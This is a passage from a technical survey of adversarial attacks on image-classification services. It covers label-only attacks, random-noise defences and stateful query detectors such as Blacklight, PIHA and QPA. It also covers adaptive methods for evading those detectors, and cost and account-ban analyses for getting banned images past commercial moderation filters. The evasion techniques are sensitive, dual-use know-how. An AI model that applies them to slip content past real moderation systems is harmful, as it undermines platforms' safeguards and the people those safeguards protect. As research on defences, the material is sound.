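That conclusion is right about distance but leaves out the number of queries. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump could need a million for one image. The researchers also used full access to the model to find the exact point on each line where the right and wrong labels were equally likely, and measured the distance there. A real attacker would have to find that point from noisy labels, or go a little past it to be safe.

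### How much noise costs each side

The formula behind PopSkipJump's sample size shows how much protection noise buys. Write each answer as +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original one, and suppose the service flips a share e of the answers at random. An answer that should be +1 is then +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e. Its average is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

The useful part of each answer therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random part stays about the same size. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' approximation, an estimate of the normal direction from n queries in an image with d numbers has an expected cosine of

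1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²))

Here α measures how much one answer reveals, and it is proportional to 1 − 2e. To keep the same cosine, the attacker must hold nα² constant, so n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

Flipping 10% of the answers multiplies the number of queries needed by 1/0.8² = 1.56, so HopSkipJump's first estimate would need 156 queries instead of 100. The table compares this increase with the effect of the flips on a two-label filter that is right 95% of the time without them.

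| Answers flipped | Attacker's queries per estimate | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 times | 95.0% |
| 5% | 1.23 times | 90.5% |
| 10% | 1.56 times | 86.0% |
| 20% | 2.78 times | 77.0% |
| 45% | 100 times | 54.5% |

This is a poor trade-off for the vendor, because making the attacker send 100 times as many queries would leave the filter barely more accurate than a coin toss. The formula leaves out the binary search, which also needs extra queries, but customers still wouldn't accept that many errors.

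The MNIST test was easier for the attacker than flipping 10% of the answers would be. When the service replaces a wrong label with another label at random, only one of the nine alternatives is the original label, so most replacements leave the +1 unchanged. By the same reasoning, the attacker needs about 27% more queries per estimate. In practice, PopSkipJump used 11% more queries in total than HopSkipJump without noise, and 37% more when 10% of the labels were random.

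Noise concentrated near the boundary gives much more protection for the same loss of accuracy. Byun and colleagues' input noise flipped about a quarter of the answers attackers received, while lowering ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. By the formula, that flip rate would mean attackers need four times as many queries, but this is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that flips are equally likely everywhere.

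An attacker can also reduce the number of extra queries by sampling farther from the boundary. In the four-pixel example with noise of 0.01, suppose the attacker starts on the boundary and moves straight across it. At a distance of 0.001, the label is right only 54% of the time, and the attacker would need about 157 times as many queries as without noise. At a distance of 0.01, the label is right 84% of the time, and the attacker would need only about 2.1 times as many. In a real network, the boundary curves, which limits how far from it the attacker can sample.

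### Does the noise average out?

Nguyen and colleagues assume that small noise leaves the model's average scores unchanged, and they count an attack as successful only if the label with the highest average score is wrong. Under these conditions, every adversarial example for the original model also works against the defended one. The noise can hide an adversarial example from the attacker for a time but can't remove it. If the service returns scores, repeated queries will eventually reveal the original ones.

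Byun and colleagues argue that a neural network's average answer over noisy copies of an input can differ from its answer to the original, because the network doesn't respond in proportion to its input. Their simplest example is a function that sums the squares of the input values. For an input of 150,528 zeros, the true answer is 0, but with noise of 0.01 the average answer is about 15. An attacker who averages many answers would therefore converge on about 15 instead of 0.

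The objection is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show that the defence works. The attacker needs to fool the noisy service, not recover the original model. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out, the service's majority answer over unlimited queries is itself an ordinary classifier with a fixed boundary. Nothing guarantees that this boundary is much farther from the original image than the original model's boundary. Randomised smoothing can certify a minimum distance, but with noise of 0.01 and 10,000 votes, the certified L2 radius would be at most about 0.03.

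Label-only attackers can average only labels, and the most common label can differ from the one with the highest average score. Suppose a model that chooses between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a score of 0.55 in 60% of its answers and 0.10 in the rest. The average score for "cat" is 0.37, so "dog" has the higher average, but most answers are still "cat". If the noise is small, this should happen mostly near the decision boundary.

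Byun and colleagues tested how much averaging helps by giving HopSkipJump the majority label from several queries at each point. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01 and an L2 budget of 1. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of images after 10,000 queries.

| Total queries | One query per point | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 queries per point) |
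| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 queries per point) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 queries per point) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 queries per point) |

Their conclusion that the query budget limits what averaging can achieve holds at 10,000 queries, but at 200,000 averaging raised the success rate by half. A simple majority vote is also inefficient, because it uses as many queries on easy points as on hard ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump with majority voting needed far more queries than PopSkipJump to get equally close, even when both sampled at the same distance. An attacker could therefore achieve more than the 46.6% with 200,000 queries.

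The success rate can also understate the threat to a filter that checks each upload once. An image that gets past the filter 30% of the time doesn't count as adversarial under Nguyen and colleagues' definition, but someone who uploads it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. The randomness helps the attacker in this case, unless the service blocks repeat uploads of images it has already refused.

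### Newer defences under adaptive attack

Dashtbani and colleagues compared several randomised defences when Square Attack averages the scores from repeated queries. The figures are success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an L-infinity budget of 0.05:

| Defence | One query per point | Ten queries per point |
|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense, noise of 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| Random Noise Defense, noise of 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% |
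| Randomised features | 58.9% | 71.6% |
| Boundary Defense | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

Averaging helped the attacker against every defence, though the attacker was allowed up to 10,000 queries per image instead of 1,000. Random Logit Scaling held up best, but it is the only defence in the table that does not hinder a label-only attacker at all.

Nguyen and colleagues also found, in their own test, that averaging answers weakens the defense. With up to 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut a ResNet-50's accuracy under Square Attack from 54.5% to 21.1% with noise in the hidden layers, and from 52.9% to 13.3% with input noise. Both papers used score-based attacks in these tests, so PopSkipJump's results are still more direct evidence about attackers who see only labels.

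Noise is also a poor defence against attackers who rely less on the service's answers. Byun and colleagues found that small input noise alone couldn't stop an attack that got its search directions from substitute models. Adding adversarial training cut that attack's success rate after 20,000 queries from 100% to 42.4%. The 42.4% includes images the model got wrong before any attack.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar benefit on a small CIFAR-10 network under Square Attack with 1,000 queries. Accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both. Neither combined test averaged repeated answers, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. But averaging takes many more queries, so a service that keeps records would have a better chance of noticing the attack.

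## Can a service recognise an attack from its query history?

A label-only attack usually sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. In stateful detection, the service compares each query with earlier ones and acts when several look like parts of one attack. The first detector to compare queries across all accounts stopped every standard attack its developers tried, but attackers can learn from rejections how different their queries need to be to avoid detection. Newer detectors examine whole sequences of queries, and their developers have mostly tested them against attacks designed for older detectors.

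### The parts of a detector

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, break a detector down into parts that work alongside the classifier:

- The feature extractor reduces each picture to a short description, so that similar pictures get similar descriptions.
- The query store keeps the descriptions of earlier queries. Its space is limited, so the service has to empty it from time to time.
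- The similarity test measures how close a new description is to the stored ones and compares the result with a threshold.
- The action is what the service does when a query is too close to earlier ones, such as rejecting it or banning the account.

Two well-known detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, differ from each other only in the feature extractor, but both differ from Chen, Carlini and Wagner's earlier detector in all four parts:

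| Detector | Feature extractor | Query store | Similarity test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector (2019) | Neural network | One per account | Average distance to the 50 nearest queries | Ban the account |
| Blacklight (2020) | Hashes of rounded pixel values | Shared by all accounts | Matching hashes with the nearest query | Reject the query |
| PIHA (2023) | Hashes of local light-and-dark patterns, after smoothing | Shared by all accounts | Matching hashes with the nearest query | Reject the query |

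### Watching each account separately

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector designed for services that return only a label. It compares pictures using a neural network trained to turn each one into a point, with similar pictures close together. An attacker could have evaded a direct comparison of pixels with a small rotation, which changes many pixel values. The training loss grows with the distance between the points for two versions of the same picture. It also penalises two different pictures if their points are closer than a set margin.

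For each new query, the detector averages the distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. The researchers chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the images if the whole CIFAR-10 training set were sent as queries. They tried to evade the detector with "query blinding", in which the attacker rotates, shifts or otherwise alters each query to hide its similarity to the others. They concluded that the detector remained secure.

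The main weakness of Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector is that it needs about 50 queries to recognise an attack, and the attacker can then continue from another account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an attack that needed 328 queries. The detector rejected six of them and banned an account each time, but the service answered the other 322. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that each new account would cost the attacker something, so their defence depends on that cost.

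Putting every customer's queries in one store would close this gap, but comparing each new query with all of them would take too long. Huiying Li and colleagues found that checking one query against a million small images took about 240 times as long as classifying it.

### One query through Blacklight

Blacklight makes a shared store practical by replacing the neural network with hashes. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number. The same data always gives the same number, but even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Blacklight*, describe how this works for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 brightness values:

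1. **Rounding.** Blacklight divides the 256 brightness levels into bands 50 levels wide and keeps only the band for each value. Levels 120 and 128 fall in the same band, so a change from one to the other disappears.
2. **Dividing the image.** It puts the values in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. There are 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 such runs.
3. **Hashing.** It hashes each run together with a secret random number, called a salt, so an attacker can't predict the results.
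4. **Making a fingerprint.** It keeps the 50 largest hashes.
5. **Comparing.** It rejects the query if more than 25 of those hashes match the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Suppose the attacker resends the picture with a change that moves one value into the next band. That value belongs to at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average fewer than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint changes. The two fingerprints still match almost completely, so Blacklight rejects the second query.

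If a larger change moves about 105 values scattered across the image, only 3% of the total, into other bands, roughly half the runs change and the number of matches falls to about 25. Blacklight is therefore good at recognising near-copies but can miss pictures that a person would still consider almost identical.

A million of these fingerprints take up only about 2 GB, and search time hardly increases as the store grows.

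### The first claims

Huiying Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image sets in 2020. It detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected every query it flagged. On ImageNet, Blacklight first detected HopSkipJump after an average of seven queries and flagged 98.3% of the attack's queries. The 2022 version of *Blacklight* tested eight attacks and again reported a 0% success rate for them.

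The developers also tried to beat their own defence. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker stopped after each rejection and waited for the service to empty its store. With one reset a day, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

Another test gave the attacker every detail of Blacklight except the salt. The attacker could then calculate changes that made each new fingerprint different enough to avoid detection, but these changes used up the whole perturbation budget within 23 queries, or within 533 if the attacker allowed as many matching hashes as Blacklight would accept. The developers concluded that this attack was impractical.

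That conclusion depends on assuming that every query stays within the perturbation budget. But the paper defines an attack as successful if its final image is close enough to the original. The images sent during the search can be much farther from it, as they are at the start of HopSkipJump. An attacker can therefore use widely spaced queries to find an adversarial example within the budget.

### Why a rejection gives information away

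A detector is also a classifier, with the labels "accepted" and "rejected", so it has its own decision boundary. The attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and from each normal answer that it was different enough. The attacker can compare the two to estimate how far apart queries need to be to avoid rejection.

Feng and colleagues used this idea in Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), a method that can be added to existing attacks. The attacker first uses the service's reactions to find a suitable spacing, then replaces any query rejected during the attack with another drawn at that spacing. The attacker isn't told whether the service has a detector or how it works, and the detector stays on throughout.

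Wider spacing could make the attack less accurate, but attackers can often increase it with little loss. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests of PopSkipJump, described in the previous section, taking samples much farther apart made little difference on models without noise. Query blinding works less well because the attacker chooses the changes without knowing how large they need to be. The changes may be too small to avoid detection or so large that the model's answers no longer help the search.

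The table gives results for four label-only attacks against Blacklight on ImageNet, with 100 images per attack. HopSkipJump and its variant QEBA were targeted, and the other two were untargeted. SurFree searches random directions without estimating the boundary's normal.

| Attack | Stops at first rejection | Replaces rejected queries | Also adjusts the spacing | Average queries per success, fully adapted |
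|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 0% | 71% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 28% | 38% | 4,262 |

For SurFree, most of the increase came from continuing after a rejection. The 0% in the first column is therefore weak evidence of how an attacker who retries would fare. HopSkipJump needed the adjusted spacing to succeed at all, probably because it samples so many points close together. PIHA did no better than Blacklight. Adapted SurFree succeeded against it on every image, and adapted HopSkipJump on 91%.

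Feng and colleagues set a generous limit on the final image, a normalised L2 budget of 0.05. If "normalised" means divided by the square root of the number of values, this equals an ordinary L2 distance of about 19.4 on these photographs. That is nearly twice the benchmark of 10 that Debenedetti and colleagues use, so these success rates would probably be lower under a stricter limit.

The same approach worked on other kinds of data. Against a malware detector with its own query store, adapting HopSkipJump raised its success rate from 0% to 100%. In a preliminary test on film reviews, Blacklight reduced a standard text attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but an adapted version succeeded 78% of the time, changing an average of 20% of the words.

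### Stricter thresholds and combined detectors

A vendor could respond by making the detector more sensitive. Feng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by raising Blacklight's threshold, the largest difference between two fingerprints that still counts as a match, from 0.5 to 0.7. Two fingerprints then match if they share about 15 of 50 hashes, instead of about 25.

The detector's false positive rate, the share of legitimate queries it wrongly flags, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. For a service that receives a million legitimate images a day, that increase would raise the number wrongly rejected from 2,000 to 9,000. All six adapted attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because they automatically increased the spacing between their queries.

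Combining detectors helped only a little. Adapted HopSkipJump succeeded on 67% of CIFAR-10 images against Blacklight and PIHA together, compared with 82% against Blacklight alone and 76% against PIHA alone. Adapted QEBA still succeeded on 91% against the pair. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector rejected a query, because the pair behaves like one stricter detector. The pair also has the false positives of both detectors.

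Replacing Blacklight's hashes with either of two widely used image-matching methods also didn't help. An adapted attack that used scores succeeded at least 96% of the time against both.

The service could return a random label for a suspicious query instead of rejecting it. This would make the detector's decisions harder to infer, but Feng and colleagues point out that an honest customer who sends the same picture twice might get a wrong answer. An attacker could also resend a picture to get a wrong label without changing the picture. The defender in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, described earlier, also returned a different label, and that defender performed much better when it could keep learning.

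### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues (2023) observe that developers usually choose feature extractors and thresholds by testing what works. They prove upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of feature extractors, and analyse how the trade-off between detecting attacks and falsely flagging legitimate queries affects an attack's progress.

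A basic result from statistics shows why such limits exist. For any detector,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different attack traffic is from honest traffic. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker spaces their queries so that TV is 0.3, a vendor that accepts a false positive rate of 0.2% can detect at most 30.2% of these queries, whichever feature extractor it uses. An extractor that discards useful information can lower this limit further.

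For Blacklight, Huiying Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that two pictures match, which was close to the rates they measured. If the two pictures share a given proportion of their 3,053 hashes, the formula gives these figures:

| Hashes in common | Match if more than 25 of 50 agree | Match if more than 15 of 50 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 1 in a million | 3% |
| 40% | 6% | 90% |
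| 50% | 44% | More than 99% |

Lowering the required number of matches catches many more pictures that share 40% of their hashes, but it also starts to catch pictures that share only 20%, some of which may come from honest customers.

Each figure is for a single pair of pictures, but a detector with a shared store compares every query with all the earlier ones in the store. Suppose two pictures from honest users have a 1 in 10 million chance of matching. If the store holds a million pictures and the comparisons are independent, about 10% of new queries from honest users would match at least one of them. A larger store lets the detector compare queries with older ones, but it also raises the false alarm rate.

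The kind of traffic affects false positives even more. Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.2% was measured on a large collection of unrelated small images. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead sent frames from 100 videos of people's faces. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA 23.66%. Detectors like these would therefore be hard to use in a service that receives camera footage or lets customers upload bursts of similar photographs.

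### Looking at a whole cluster of queries

Shaofei Li and colleagues tried to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Their detector, Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Over time, the links form clusters of related queries.

QPA adds up the similarities of all the links in a cluster. Suppose an adapted attack sends 101 queries connected by 100 links, each with a similarity of only 0.2. No single link looks suspicious, but the total is 20. Two almost identical holiday photographs might have a similarity of 0.9, but they form only one link, so their total is also 0.9.

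A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high totals, and a neural network then examines their shape. HopSkipJump, for instance, produces a branching pattern because it samples around one point and then moves to another. The network is important for avoiding false alarms. In a test with HopSkipJump, the average false positive rate without it was 5.29%.

With both parts in place, QPA wrongly flagged 0.23% of the video frames. Attacks adapted with OARS succeeded against QPA 4.08% of the time on average across four image sets, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. On ImageNet, none of the six adapted attacks succeeded. The highest success rate was 20%, for a score-based attack on CIFAR-10, and QEBA reached 18% on the same images. Shaofei Li and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before QPA has enough information.

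These tests used only query blinding and OARS, both of which existed before QPA. OARS can adapt to QPA's rejections, but only by changing the distance between individual queries. It is not designed to break up a cluster of queries or disguise its shape, the features QPA relies on. The results therefore show that QPA stops attacks built for older detectors, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

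### Attacks that avoid looking similar

An attacker can sometimes evade a detector without probing it first. Liu and colleagues added random variation to DPAttack's queries so that their fingerprints wouldn't match. Blacklight detected none of these attacks on ImageNet, although it detected 95% of the attacks by one rival method and 100% of those by the others. This result confirms that Blacklight is no longer a strong defence, but it doesn't show whether DPAttack could also evade newer detectors such as QPA.

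Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested three newer detectors. They describe all three as claiming 0% success for OARS attacks, although QPA's own paper reports the average of 4.08% given above. The other two are:

- **AdvQDet**, which compares pictures using a neural network trained to recognise altered copies. If a new picture is too similar to an earlier one, the service returns the earlier picture's label. Its developers report that it notices attacks after about three queries.
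- **GWAD**, which looks at how each query differs from the one before. It summarises these changes over a series of queries, ideally 256, and compares the pattern with those of known attacks.

Ali and colleagues found that GWAD and QPA were vulnerable to attacks under the L-infinity norm, which their developers had hardly tested. AdvQDet resisted the existing L-infinity attacks, so the researchers designed a new one, DazzlePatch. It keeps the centre of the target picture but surrounds it with the border of a different photograph in every query. The attack searches for changes to the centre that fool the classifier, then restores the original border. The queries can look very different from each other because only the final picture has to stay within the perturbation budget.

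DazzlePatch succeeded on 39% of images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the same budget AdvQDet's developers had used. It succeeded on 54% at 0.07 and 75.5% at 0.09. These figures include successes from up to 22 restarts. If the attacker had to wait for a daily reset of the query store before each restart, the whole process would take about three weeks, compared with an estimated three years for the attack on Blacklight.

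The attacker in these tests could see the model's scores, which DazzlePatch uses to guide its search and to make the wrong answer more secure before restoring the border. A label-only attacker would have less information, so the success rates don't apply directly to the attacks considered here. But the method of hiding similarity doesn't depend on scores, so label-only attacks could also use it.

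Ali and colleagues then added random cropping, in which the service cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it before classifying it. This reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. Even if that reduction applied to the highest attack success rate against AdvQDet, about half the attacks would still succeed.

Combining randomness with detection still makes sense, because an attacker has to repeat queries to average out the random answers, and detectors are designed to flag repeated queries. The attacker could try to average over queries with different borders, but this would make each answer less useful.

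### Looking for a pattern over time

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (June 2026), De Zhang Lee, Han Fang and Ee-Chien Chang proposed another way to separate attacks from harmless groups of similar pictures. Their detector first collects similar queries using a randomised version of Blacklight's fingerprints, then checks how the model's scores change over time.

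The detector takes the label the model gave to the first picture in a group and tracks that label's score through the rest. It then uses the Ljung–Box statistical test to check whether later scores are related to earlier ones. They should be related during an attack, because the attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries. Scores for a series of camera images should vary more independently. A label-only service can use this method too, because the vendor can see the scores even if its customers can't.

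Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and camera images, and compared their detector with Blacklight. The ImageNet results below are averages over five attacks:

| Detector | Detection rate | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, published settings | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| New detector | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but made it miss nearly half the attack queries. The new detector caught more attack queries and raised fewer false alarms than Blacklight with its published settings. It also caught far more attack queries than the tuned version, with no false alarms on CIFAR-10 but some on ImageNet. The paper's summary gives 0.06 as the maximum false positive rate, but that is the ImageNet average, and the highest rate for a single attack was 0.09.

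The paper also defines the false positive rate in two ways. The first is the usual definition, the share of honest queries that the detector flags. For a service that receives a million honest images a day, a 6% rate would then mean 60,000 wrongly flagged queries daily. The second is the share of flagged queries that are honest, which could mean far fewer false alarms at the same rate if attacks are rare. A vendor would need to know which definition applies before using the detector.

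In a separate test on series of 50 queries, the detector flagged all 100 attack series and none of the 300 harmless ones. The harmless series included successive camera images and noisy copies of a single picture. Blacklight, with its published settings, wrongly flagged nearly all the camera series.

### Did anyone attack the new part?

Lee and colleagues also tested OARS against their detector, but only against its first part, which looks for similar queries. The adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack both failed on all 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. Lee and colleagues argue that evading this part alone requires so much noise that the attack stops working.

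This test may have been weak, because the same attacks also had 0% success against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% for adapted HopSkipJump and 98% for the adapted Boundary Attack. The two studies used different models, but a gap this large suggests that the attacks in the newer study were not working as well as they could. Even if they were, zero successes in 20 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

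None of the tests targeted the time pattern. This matters because some attack queries don't depend on the answers to the ones just before them. In HopSkipJump, for example, the attacker can choose all the samples for one estimate of the normal direction in advance and send them in any order. The detector's scores for these samples might look much like its scores for the noisy copies it correctly ignored.

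The main experiments used only the first 50 queries of each attack. For HopSkipJump, these include the opening binary search, in which each query depends on the previous answer. The detector's perfect score may therefore partly reflect how easy the start of an attack is to recognise. A stronger test would cover later stages and let the attacker reorder queries or mix several searches.

### Attacks that finish too soon

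Detectors that look for patterns across several queries also need time to collect those queries. QPA examines only clusters of more than 15 queries and took an average of about 18 queries to detect the standard attacks on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues' detector needs at least 15 similar queries, and its average on ImageNet was as high as 45. Blacklight usually detects an attack within ten queries, but it is easier to evade and produces more false alarms on similar pictures.

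This delay mattered little when attacks needed thousands of queries. But DPAttack's successful attacks used a median of 44 queries on ResNet-50 and an average of about 20 on commercial services, so many of them could finish before a slower detector had received enough queries to recognise them.

Huiying Li and colleagues anticipated attacks that need fewer queries, so they tested Blacklight on shortened records of existing attacks. With each record cut to ten queries, Blacklight still detected 91% of the HopSkipJump attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary Attacks and 31% of the attacks that used another label-only method. A transfer attack that succeeds on its first try sends only one query, so the service has no earlier queries to compare it with.

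## What does an attack cost, and can cost deter it?

A service that can't rule out adversarial examples might still make them too expensive to be worth finding. Query fees are far too low to do this. Suspending accounts works better against someone who needs to get thousands of banned pictures through, but an attacker who needs only one success can usually afford enough accounts.

### Query fees

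Feng and colleagues calculated the cost of their adapted attacks at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, which they said services such as Clarifai, Google and Microsoft typically charge. Evading a detector raised the number of queries for a score-based attack on small images from 900 to about 1,500, which added less than $1. Evasion added about $18 to a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet photographs. Choosing settings for a new set of images took about 1,000 more queries and less than 15 minutes.

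Prices have hardly changed since. In July 2026, AWS charged $0.001 per image for labelling or moderation with Rekognition, its image-analysis service, for up to a million images a month (*Amazon Rekognition pricing*). The entry price was the same in 2021 (*Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%*). In September 2025, Google Cloud charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling, with the first 1,000 each month free (*Cloud Vision pricing*).

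An attacker also pays for attempts that fail. The table applies the same $1 to $1.50 rate to Feng and colleagues' label-only attacks on ImageNet images protected by Blacklight. The last column assumes that every failed attack used all 100,000 allowed queries.

| Attack | Fees for an average success | Fees per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | $1.00–$1.50 | $9–$13 |
| Boundary Attack | $4–$6 | $167–$251 |
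| HopSkipJump | $28–$41 | $128–$191 |
| QEBA | $38–$57 | $138–$207 |

A sensible attacker would give up on a difficult image long before 100,000 queries, so the real cost probably lies between the two columns. Even $200 is a small expense for someone who stands to gain thousands of dollars.

Charging more wouldn't solve the problem, because honest customers pay the same fee. To make a 20-query attack cost $100, a vendor would have to charge $5 per image. A customer who labels a million images a month would then pay $5 million instead of $1,000.

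### Tests on four commercial services

Attacks that need only 20 queries already exist. Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack and ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in their tests, on four image-labelling services. They used ImageNet photographs and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries per success in brackets. The DPAttack figures are for the version that adjusts its block size to each image.

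| Service | ADBA, L-infinity 0.05 | DPAttack, L-infinity 0.05 | DPAttack, L-infinity 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 99% (16) |

A second version, with a fixed block size, succeeded slightly less often in most of the tests, but its median number of queries ranged from only 4 to 22 across them. At Google's list price, 21 queries cost about three cents, and the free monthly allowance would cover about 50 successful attacks.

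Three cents is enough to get a wrong label on an ordinary photograph, but evading a filter takes more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues needed 225 queries with RayS to reach a median change of 32/255 against the commercial detector of sexual imagery described in the first section. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that would cost only 34 cents.

Fees limit researchers more than attackers, because an attacker may need only one image. Testing one attack on 200 images with 5,000 queries each would cost up to $1,500. Because of the cost, Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with only one other attack on these services. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier tests on commercial systems used three to five images.

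### Why a rejected upload costs more

Someone attacking a social network's filter usually pays no fee at all, because posting is free. The cost comes from uploads that the filter flags as forbidden, since these can lead to a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

The researchers estimated the costs of flagged and accepted uploads from the rules that large platforms published in 2023. Facebook stopped an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. They concluded that a flagged upload costs the attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one.

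Ordinary label-only attacks do badly on this measure because at least half of their queries get flagged. A binary search, for example, repeatedly crosses the decision boundary. If there are 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, the search takes about ten queries, and about five get flagged.

The attacker can instead start from an accepted picture and move towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first rejection. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one gets flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until the first rejection, then go back one large step and continue in small ones. That takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

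Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into four existing attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The table shows two of the attacks on ImageNet, with costs in units of one flagged query. The RayS rows use an L-infinity target of 8/255 and the HopSkipJump rows use an L2 target of 10, so costs are comparable only between an attack and its own stealthy version.

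| Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 times as much | Cost if a flag costs 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 84 | 244 | 244 |
| Stealthy RayS | 103 | about 290 | 103 | 103 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 | 955 | 953 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | about 610 | about 1.1 million | about 1,750 | about 720 |

The stealthy version of RayS is clearly better for the attacker. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues' stealthy L2 attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many total queries as the ordinary versions, and the researchers consider them probably impractical.

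One version of RayS searches in two stages and stops early. It cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged ones by 8%, so it beats the original however heavily flagged queries are penalized.

### Attacks that adjust to the penalty

*Rewriting the Budget* describes a way to adapt an attack to any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an accepted one. If a flag costs nine times as much as an accepted query, the search tests a point one-tenth of the way from the accepted end of the remaining interval instead of the midpoint, so most of its queries get accepted. At a ratio of 1,000, an ordinary binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as the adapted search.

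The method also changes how the attack estimates the boundary's normal direction. HopSkipJump samples points around the boundary, and about half of them get flagged. The new method moves the centre of the samples into the accepted region and gives extra weight to the few that still get flagged. In some settings these changes improved results by up to 40%.

The paper also warns against treating accepted uploads as free. Its example is a stealthy attack on X that makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. At 2,400 posts a day, an attacker who opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit would need about 400 more for the unflagged queries. A patient attacker could instead spread the million posts over ten accounts for six weeks, so the daily limit would slow the attack without requiring more accounts.

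If a vendor doubles the penalty for a flagged upload, the attacker's total cost usually rises by a factor of less than two, because the attacker can switch to a search that triggers fewer flags.

### How many accounts does an attacker need?

Debenedetti and colleagues calculate that, on a platform that restricts accounts after seven violations, an attacker using RayS would need 25 accounts to get past the commercial detector, because 172 queries would be flagged. Their stealthy version of RayS would need 12 accounts, with 79 of its 311 queries flagged. These account numbers are hypothetical, because the detector they attacked is sold as a service and is meant to receive images that get flagged.

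Feng and colleagues counted accounts in a different situation, where the service bans an account for sending similar queries. They ran standard attacks against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector on CIFAR-10, switching accounts after each ban:

| Attack | Feedback used | Success rate | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 98% | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | Label | 100% | 146 | 3 |
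| Boundary Attack | Label | 100% | 680 | 14 |
| QEBA | Label | 100% | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 100% | 1,063 | 21 |

The totals include about 50 queries and one account that the attacker uses to learn how the service responds. An attack needs roughly one account per 50 queries, so a 20-query attack would finish on its first account. The vendor could ban accounts after fewer similar queries, but Feng and colleagues point out that this would ban far more honest customers.

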